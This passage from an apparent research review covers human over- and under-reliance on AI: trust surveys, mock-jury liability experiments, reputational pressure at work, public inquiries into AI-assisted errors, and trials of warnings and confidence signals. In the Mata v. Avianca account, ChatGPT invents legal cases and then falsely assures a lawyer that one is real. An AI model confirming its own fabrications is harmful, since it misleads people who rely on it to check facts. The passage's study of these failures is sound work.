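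Both sides may be right about different kinds of error. Stepping in when needed works if something alerts the supervisor, as a failed check did in the programming experiment. The official who supervises this way will probably notice if the agent stops halfway through the 200 claims, but she may well miss that it applied last year's income limit to all of them.

### Agents in hospitals, finance and government

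None of these studies set out to observe people supervising agents in a hospital, a financial firm or a public agency. Even in other settings, studies rarely measure both the decision to delegate and the use of advice, according to a review of 66 studies of people working with AI that Gor and colleagues cite.

*Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's February study, mentions some agents already operating in healthcare and finance, although most of the actions in the study were low-risk. Companies in these sectors do not always use agents for professional decisions, however. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, which Anthropic describes as a change to how Garner Health develops software.

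Programmers can often test an agent's work within minutes and sometimes restore an earlier version, advantages that many professionals lack. Even so, 40% of the file-damage reports with a known outcome described losses that the user could not fully recover. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded the timing. A benefits office gets slower feedback, so its staff would see fewer of the failures that made programmers look more closely. But they would have more reason to check than Anthropic's testers, who knew they were working in a test environment.

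## Surveys and mock juries on trust and blame

Logs record what people did with an AI's output, but not what they think of AI or who they expect will blame them for a mistake. Researchers use surveys to ask people directly about their trust in AI. They use experiments with mock jurors, patients and evaluators to study how others judge a professional who follows or overrules an AI. Professionals may take that judgement into account whatever they believe about the AI's accuracy.

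### What people say

One of the largest surveys reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). KPMG (2025), which collaborated on the survey, reports that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet when asked about work, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they were making mistakes because of AI. The survey covered employees in general, so bank staff and civil servants may differ.

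In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, a 2026 survey, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI output, and 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Wolters Kluwer has an interest in these results because it sells UpToDate, one of the databases clinicians use to check answers.

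The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February. About three-quarters said AI tools gave them an advantage in caring for patients. But only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Their good opinion of AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how they would treat a diagnosis it proposed.

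Surveys seem to disagree about how comfortable patients are with AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Five months later, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported a Gallup poll in which most Americans were comfortable with AI weighing in on their care, as long as humans oversaw it. Both findings can be true, because the same person may welcome an AI that advises a doctor and object to one that replaces the doctor. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers underestimated how open patients were.

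### Why stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour

Many people act on AI advice that they do not strongly trust. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025 and found that a quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Only 4% of these users strongly trusted its accuracy, yet about 14 million adults reported skipping a visit to a doctor or other provider after using it. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner in the survey, estimates that there are over 66 million users. If 4% of them strongly trust the AI, that is fewer than three million people, so at least 11 million of those who skipped a visit did not strongly trust it. Some of them may have been right to skip the visit, for instance because the problem was minor.

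Patients often don't know whether they are relying on AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, based on the same June survey as the 60% figure, 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were unsure. Patients who say they distrust medical AI may already have followed a treatment plan it helped write.

People may also hide what they do. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites research in which people under-reported their use of AI in a university survey because they thought it looked bad. Even people who answer honestly about their checking can't report the mistakes they failed to notice. The programmers who missed an agent's silent defects were almost as confident in their work as those who fixed them, so the 73% of clinicians who feel able to spot a wrong answer may not be good at it. Trust ratings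 are also an unreliable guide to behavior, as the nurse study found no sign that participants accepted wrong advice less often when their trust fell.

The American Medical Association asked physicians which regulatory actions would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average, and 31% of physicians ranked them first. Since such frameworks would not make AI tools more accurate, some of what doctors call distrust may be uncertainty about who will take the blame.

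### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overruled an AI

Their concern has some basis. Bettelheim's November 2026 report on doctors who disagree with AI drew on a set of experiments. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they appeared in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

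Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed, apart from the exact figure in the last row, which comes from Bettelheim:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
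| The AI flagged the bleeding | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the share of participants who sided with the patient was 23 percentage points higher when the AI had flagged the bleeding than when the AI had missed it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Learning the AI's error rate also made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and assume it gets everything right.

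Jurors may also have a better reason. If software could find the bleeding, it was probably visible, so a radiologist who missed it looks more careless. The strength of that inference depends on how many false alarms the software raises. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, only ten of which show real bleeding, and a radiologist dismisses 85 of the false alarms and one of the real cases. She was right in 85 of her 86 dismissals, but a jury would hear only about the one she got wrong. Without the false-alarm rate, jurors cannot tell her from a radiologist who ignores the AI out of habit.

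In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the radiologist's way of working also affects how often people side with the patient. They gave 282 people a similar brain-bleed case in which the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 74.7% sided with the patient. When he had read it once without the AI and again with it, 52.9% did. The difference is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

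Reading the scan twice did not help this patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong answer. It may have made the radiologist look more diligent, but the experiment did not test why jurors were more lenient. Adopting double reading for legal protection could also change how a hospital's radiologists use the AI. The dermatologists who ignored most of the AI's correct answers had likewise just recorded their own answers, so double reading might increase under-reliance while reducing the penalty for it.

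### Standard care and the AI's recommendation

German courts usually rely on independent medical experts instead of juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the views of 248 German doctors with those of 1,202 US and 1,358 German members of the public. Participants read about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy harmed her. An AI had recommended a standard or nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

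The study groups its results by whether the doctor accepted the advice. Grouping them by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI's support from the effect of standard care:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Nonstandard dose, AI for it | Nonstandard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
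| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Among the German public, the AI's support clearly raised the rating only when the doctor gave the standard dose. Among German doctors, it clearly did so only for the nonstandard dose. When the AI had recommended that dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one.

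A doctor whose AI recommends standard care therefore has two reasons to follow it. If the AI recommends something unusual, those reasons conflict and roughly cancel out, leaving her freer to use her own judgement. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI to tailor treatment. But their results also suggest that the law could encourage over-reliance when the AI recommends standard care that a doctor can see is wrong for her patient, because rejecting that advice carries the greatest legal risk.

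The American pattern has lasted through several years of rapid change in AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) used the same scenario in March 2020 and found the same pattern. Tacconelli and colleagues found it again in 2023.

### What mock juries cannot establish about real courts

Few real cases exist to compare these results with. Bettelheim reports few established precedents on how AI affects malpractice liability, and most malpractice claims end before a jury reaches a verdict. Mock jurors read a short description in which the AI's finding stands out, then answer alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts, who may argue about whether the bleeding was visible or how often the AI raises false alarms, and then deliberate. Their inattention also has consequences for the people in court. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half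 of their US participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

The percentages also don't measure a doctor's overall risk of losing a lawsuit, because every scenario starts with a patient who has been harmed and has sued. That risk also depends on how often her decisions harm patients and how often those patients sue. Following the AI could lower her risk if it prevents enough harm, even if juries treated every mistake alike, and could raise it if it leads to more harm, even if juries were lenient.

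None of these experiments tested whether legal risk changes doctors' decisions. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that the risk could affect those decisions indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers' requirements. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. A doctor who believed the headlines might do this even if real juries were more forgiving than mock ones.

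### Patients who hear two opinions

Patients also react badly when a doctor plays down an AI's warning, even if nobody is harmed. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults in April and May 2024 to imagine receiving the results of a lung cancer scan. A low-risk result (a 1–2% chance of cancer) came with advice to repeat the scan in six months, and a medium-risk result (5–15%) came with advice to have a more detailed scan immediately. Participants then chose which scan to have.

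| Result | Followed the radiologist | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: both low risk | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Radiologist: low risk; AI: medium risk | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Radiologist: medium risk; AI: low risk | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Participants were less willing to follow the radiologist only when the AI had recommended more testing than the radiologist did. They also rated that radiologist lower, at an average of 6.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups, including the one whose radiologist recommended more testing than the AI.

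The radiologist's warning influenced participants nearly twice as much as the AI's. Compared with the group in which both reported low risk, a warning from the AI alone raised the share choosing the immediate scan by 15 points, while a warning from the radiologist alone raised it by 28. Participants seem to have taken a warning from either source seriously, which is reasonable if they thought either could be right. People who generally prefer more medical treatment were especially unhappy with a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI.

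The mock jurors and these imagined patients therefore put similar pressure on a radiologist. She risks more blame and a lower rating if she dismisses an AI's warning, but patients do not penalise her for raising a concern that the AI did not. This pressure favours more testing, so it encourages her to over-rely on the AI's false alarms more than on its all-clear results.

### When an employer can see who follows the AI

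People may worry that following an AI at work makes them look incompetent. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers to categorise images. They answered first, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. A human-resources evaluator would help choose 30% of them for a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw how many of each worker's final answers were right and, for only some workers, how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

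Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy was also lower when switching was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. These workers took about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the answers were no more accurate, and they did not become better at choosing when to switch. If the whole loss came from switching less, they lost about 63 right answers for every 100 switches they avoided. They under-relied on the AI even though nothing had made it seem less accurate, and even though they knew the evaluator had been told to choose whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI help.

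Almog then let the workers choose whether public feedback would highlight their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. Workers who learned that the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI were more than twice as likely to choose confidence. They seem to have feared that they would look unsure of themselves if they often followed the AI. Telling workers that the evaluator had been assured of their strong record did not remove the effect.

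Their fear was realistic. When Almog rehired some workers to rate others, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, even though the raters' own pay depended only on choosing an accurate partner. Doctors may judge colleagues similarly. In an experiment Almog cites, physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. However, categorising images for ten dollars is very different from treating patients, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital.

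### How liability and reputation change the decision to follow an AI

A simple model shows how these pressures can separate a person's reliance from her beliefs. Suppose either a professional or the AI is right, and she thinks the chance that it is the AI is *q*. A mistake costs her *a* if she followed the AI and *b* if she overruled it. Following the AI also costs her *r* in reputation, whether or not it is right. On average, following the AI costs her (1 − *q*)*a* + *r*, and overruling it costs her *qb*. Following it is better for her if

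*q* > (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b*)

If she loses the same amount from either kind of mistake and nobody minds her following the AI, the threshold is 50%, so she follows whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. Suppose instead that she loses 100 if she wrongly follows the AI and 150 if she wrongly overrules it, close to the ratio between the brain-bleed verdicts. The threshold falls to 40%, so she follows advice she gives a 45% chance of being right, even though she believes it is probably wrong. If following the AI also damages her reputation, and she counts that as a loss of 50 whether or not the AI is right, the threshold rises to 60%. She then rejects advice she gives a 55% chance of being right.

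Her trust could be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so teaching her how accurate the AI is would not change what she does. Concern for her reputation can also lead her either to follow the AI or to hold back from it, depending on what her employer values. Workers in Almog's study had reason to hold back, whereas clinicians at Penda Health had reason to follow the AI because their managers tracked unresolved alerts.

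## Case reports and official inquiries

Inquiries into real mistakes can show who in an organisation could have caught a machine's error and why nobody did, which experiments and logs usually leave out. In most of the cases below, trust in the machine explains only part of what went wrong.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group at Birmingham City Council about an upcoming match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend. Eight days later, the police gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, a match that never took place. In a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary reports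 that someone he interviewed from the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026).

The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because it first appeared afterwards. Other AI output may have contributed. According to the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the police had already sent the group a letter on 10 October with questionable claims about violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Some of these claims came from an AI search, but the committee does not specify which. The letter claimed that people had been thrown into the river, but Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had ended up in a canal, and that he was a Maccabi supporter.

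Several people could easily have caught these errors. Anyone could have looked up the West Ham match, and the force had official Dutch reports that contradicted its account of Amsterdam. But Cooke found that some material in the written report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The safety group asked for a clearer rationale but, in the committee's view, did not properly challenge the one it received.

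The senior officers who presented the material may not have known that an AI was involved, so they did not necessarily trust AI too much. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to the chief constable. He told MPs in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search, before correcting himself in writing. People cannot match their trust to the reliability of a source they do not know about. His officers were relying on the work of a colleague who had relied on Copilot.

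Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, meaning that the force too readily accepted claims that fitted its view of the fans as dangerous. The force seems to have behaved like the Dutch police officers in the mock predictive policing experiment, who found information more convincing when it matched what they already thought. At least one error was human. The report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. Banning Copilot would have kept the West Ham match out of the report, but it would not have prevented this error.

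The fans could not attend, and the committee found that the affair significantly damaged the force's relations with the local Jewish community. It is unclear how much of this harm to attribute to AI, since the force also had genuine intelligence about planned protests and threats against the visitors. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026), and he stepped down the same month. He received £57,800 (Coventry Observer, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*). In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

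### Invented references in a report and a court brief

Deloitte's staff, by contrast, knew they were using AI and had been trained to check it. Australia's employment department, DEWR, had hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist. In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) said staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for two small jobs just before publication. One was to shorten a summary of a court case. The other was to complete and format the citations, using the drafts and a full list of sources that staff supplied.

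The reviewers therefore had a list they could have used to check every reference. Deloitte says they reviewed the output and corrected some errors but not all. The letter does not explain why they missed the rest. Perhaps they assumed that a task as minor as formatting would not change the content, so they checked the punctuation but not whether the cited books existed. Every team member had received training on the technology's limits and the importance of checking output against sources. The physicians in Pakistan also accepted errors after taking a course on evaluating AI output.

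In September, Deloitte said the review had followed its training and policies, but in an apology to DEWR on 14 October, it accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). If the later statement is right, weak management mattered at least as much as any one person's trust in the AI.

An outside welfare academic found the errors in Deloitte's report and, according to emails released by DEWR, raised them with a journalist, who then contacted the department. According to the Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, officials told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22%. The Greens also say that the report contained fabricated quotes, whereas DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the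 revisions as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. Taxpayers were the clearest losers, and nothing in these documents suggests that a welfare recipient lost money because of the invented references.

Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite a 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* about a brief that contained six cases invented by a language model. A New York lawyer representing a passenger who was suing the airline asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. This check was nearly worthless because ChatGPT had invented the case.

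The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. The judge fined the lawyers who filed the brief, and their firm, $5,000, partly because they stood by the citations after others had questioned them. Misplaced trust explains why the lawyers cited the cases but not their delay in withdrawing them.

### Medicare's AI pilot

Deloitte's consultants and the New York lawyer could decide how carefully to check an AI's work, but it is less clear how much freedom clinicians have in WISeR, the Medicare pilot that refused Keith Magnuson his steroid injection three times. The pilot has applied to 13 services in six states since January 2026. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay must request approval in advance, and private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

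The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. In principle, a clinician can therefore always overrule an AI that wrongly recommends refusal. But the clinician must still refuse a treatment that falls outside the criteria, even if they think it would help the patient. Such a refusal results from the coverage rules and would happen without AI.

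Judging whether reviewers relied too much on the AI requires knowing what it recommended, what the reviewer decided and what the criteria required. The published records contain little of this. The digital-rights group EFF, which obtained about 1,000 pages by suing CMS, says that little is known about the AI systems. It found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures do not measure over-reliance, because some refusals will have been correct (CMS chose the services because it suspected that many of these procedures were wasteful) and others may have been due to missing paperwork.

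The way CMS pays the companies gives them a reason to refuse requests even if nobody trusts the AI. They receive a share of the savings from refusals that stand, and nothing for those overturned on resubmission or appeal. CMS reduces payments to companies whose decisions are inaccurate or late, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF. Suppose a company earns 100 for each refusal that stands and makes 1,000 correct refusals, for a total of 100,000. If it adds 200 wrongful refusals and 80% of them stand, it earns 116,000. A 10% penalty leaves 104,400, still more than it would have earned without the wrongful refusals. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot, which makes wrongful refusals riskier than this example suggests.

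Some of the harm came from operational failures rather than from anyone's judgement of an AI. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes letters in which CMS criticised four of the six companies. One had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Another had sent no decision letters. A third, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

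*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous". Some of the doctors' complaints that EFF published describe patients crying in pain while they waited. Hanson points out that CMS's letters do not establish whether anyone lost necessary care. The records give good reason to criticize the rushed launch and the payment scheme, but whether the clinicians deferred to the AI remains unknown. Magnuson would have seen the same three refusals whether a reviewer had accepted the AI's answer unread or had studied his file and applied a strict rule.

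### When the rule itself was wrong

Two older scandals often appear in discussions of trust in AI, although neither involved a modern language model. One is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayments from welfare recipients. The court case that Deloitte's staff asked an AI to summarise was about this scheme.

Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. The system would flag her as overpaid, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

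The computer calculated the averages correctly, so the fault was in the rule. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging had no proper legal basis. Officials went ahead with the scheme, which promised large savings and needed fewer staff to check each case. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and later repaid hundreds of thousands of people. Better-calibrated trust in the software would have done little to help them, because the people in charge had reason to know its method was unlawful.

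The Dutch childcare benefits affair combined a harsh reading of the law with a risk-scoring model that officials could not check. The tax authority used the model to choose which applications to examine, and the model counted not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the officials who examined these applications were not told why an application had received a high score. Without that information, an official cannot tell whether a warning is justified, and may assume that something is wrong with the application.

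However, the main cause of families' ruin was the repayment demands that followed. The authority demanded back a whole year's benefit for small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill, and for years the courts accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authorities' conduct in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A perfectly accurate model would have flagged fewer innocent parents for investigation, but parents who had made small mistakes would still have faced crushing debts.

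### How many incidents involve over-reliance

Individual cases cannot show how common over-reliance is, so Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count instances of it in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. They used three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to classify whether each of the 1,339 incidents involved over-reliance, based on its title and description. They counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models classified as over-reliance.

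The true share could be considerably higher. One of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels. The researcher and the models each labelled 37 as over-reliance, but they agreed on only 26. If the human labels are right, the models wrongly included 11 incidents and missed 11 of the other 63. At the same rates, about 103 of the 147 incidents the models labelled as over-reliance would be genuine, and the models would have missed about 208 of the remaining 1,192, for a total of roughly 311 incidents, or 23% of the database. This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgement and because the paper says the models had labelled half the sample positive, which does not match the 37 in its results. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

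The definition is also broad. It covers people who believed a wrong answer, but also harm from a "lack of human supervision" and the use of AI as the only decision-maker. A company that dismisses its reviewers to save money could fall under it even if its managers knew the AI was unreliable, so the count mixes misplaced trust with cost-cutting and weak management. The researchers did not count under-reliance.

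### Why ignored warnings rarely make the news

Even a perfect count would cover only reported incidents. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) explains that the database compiles public submissions and links each incident to news coverage. When someone accepts an AI's error, it often leaves evidence that a journalist can point to, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. When an official ignores an AI's correct warning, the file usually shows an ordinary human mistake, and nobody outside the organisation learns that the AI was right.

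Suppose staff accept 1,000 wrong outputs in a year and ignore 1,000 correct outputs, and each mistake does the same harm. If 2% of the accepted errors but only 0.1% of the ignored correct outputs become public, the news will contain 20 cases of over-trust and one of under-trust. A reader would conclude that over-trust is 20 times as common, although the two are equally common. The two deaths at Penda Health that an alert might have prevented became known only because researchers had kept a record of the alerts.

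The route by which each case became public also affects which ones are well known:

| Case | Technology | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | Modern AI (Copilot) | Journalists, MPs and inspectors |
| Deloitte | Modern AI (GPT models) | An academic and a journalist |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Modern AI (ChatGPT) | The opposing lawyers |
| Medicare pilot | AI of undisclosed design | Doctors, patients and a lawsuit for records |
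| Robodebt | Simple arithmetic | Welfare recipients and their lawyers |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk-scoring model | Parents, lawyers, journalists and MPs |

All six involve a public body or a court, where outsiders can demand documents or test a claim in public. Finance has no equally well-known inquiry into staff who misjudged a modern AI, but this is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare there. Freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover a private bank's files. A bank that discovers a bad AI-assisted decision can compensate the customer quietly, and publicizing the mistake would invite lawsuits and alarm other customers. An applicant wrongly refused a loan may never learn that an AI was involved.

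The financial cases that become public tend to be those too large to hide. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, when a faulty update to its non-AI trading software sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes a rare documented example of ignored warnings. Before the market opened on the day of the loss, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Staff generally did not read such messages, and the firm had never set them up as alerts. As at the San Francisco hospital where serious alerts looked like trivial ones, the fault lay more in how the employer delivered the warnings than in employees' distrust of the machine.

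## Trials of remedies and rules on human oversight

Employers and developers can try to prevent these mistakes by changing what people see, when they see it, or what they later learn about their decisions. Lawmakers can require someone to oversee the system. Trials of these remedies have to measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance, because people who distrust everything from an AI will reject its correct answers along with its wrong ones.

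### Remedies that replace one error with the other

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three remedies on 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a warning to verify it. Another group saw highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third group saw only the model's reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves.

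The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. In the jar task, any move towards the advice counts as using it.

| Remedy | Logic: used good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Jars: used good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Warning | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
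| Answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Withholding the answer made people much better at resisting bad advice about the jars, but they also used less of the good advice. At the rates in the table, this remedy increases the number of good choices only if the AI is right in fewer than 54% of its disagreements with the user. If the AI is right in 50 of 100 disagreements, people make 53 good choices with ordinary advice and 55 when the answer is withheld. If it is right in 75, they make 72 with ordinary advice and 61 when the answer is withheld. In the three medical studies that recorded doctors' own answers, the AI was right in at least 70% of disagreements, so a remedy with these effects would have made those doctors less accurate.

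The warning did better on the logic questions, where it was the only remedy to significantly improve the balance between using good and bad advice. But that was one of 12 such comparisons, so it may have been chance. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would learn to ignore a warning that never changes, as hospital staff do with constant alarms.

### Confidence signals

A signal that varies from case to case could avoid this problem by making people suspicious only when they should be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal on 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical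 rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

Physicians given the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point gap that planted errors caused in the same team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models. All the participants had been trained in using AI, so the signals provided a benefit that training had not.

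The traffic light was based on the average confidence of three language models. The trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own model family. The researchers planned to show red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it reached 100%.

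The trial's abstract gives a single score for all six cases, which could hide an increase in under-reliance. Suppose the signals raised scores by 17.2 points on the three flawed recommendations but lowered them by 2 points on the three sound ones, because some physicians saw a red light and dropped a correct diagnosis. The average gain would still be 7.6 points. But if only 4% of recommendations were flawed, as in a clinic with a good tool, the same effects would lower the average score by 1.2 points. Separate results for sound and flawed recommendations would show whether the signals increased under-reliance.

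### When the models share an error

The traffic light can warn of a wrong diagnosis only if at least one of the three models gives it a low rating. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models rate a wrong diagnosis at 95%, 95% and 30%, the average is 73% and the light is red. If all three make the same mistake and rate it at 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for a correct diagnosis. A physician who takes the three ratings as independent opinions will then trust the wrong diagnosis more than she would have without the light.

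The trial could hardly test this, because the researchers had planted the errors rather than using ones ChatGPT had made itself. There was therefore no particular reason to expect the models to make the same errors. In a clinic, the light would be used to assess errors that GPT-5.1 had made itself and might well repeat as a rater.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and combined some of them into panels of three. The majority answer of one panel, made up of large models from three different developers, was wrong on 14.5% of questions. All three models chose the same wrong option on 7% of questions, so about half of the panel's mistakes would have produced no disagreement. The study also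 measured confidence, meaning how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Across the 34 models, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient, which is a small gap on which to base a traffic-light rating.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

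*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

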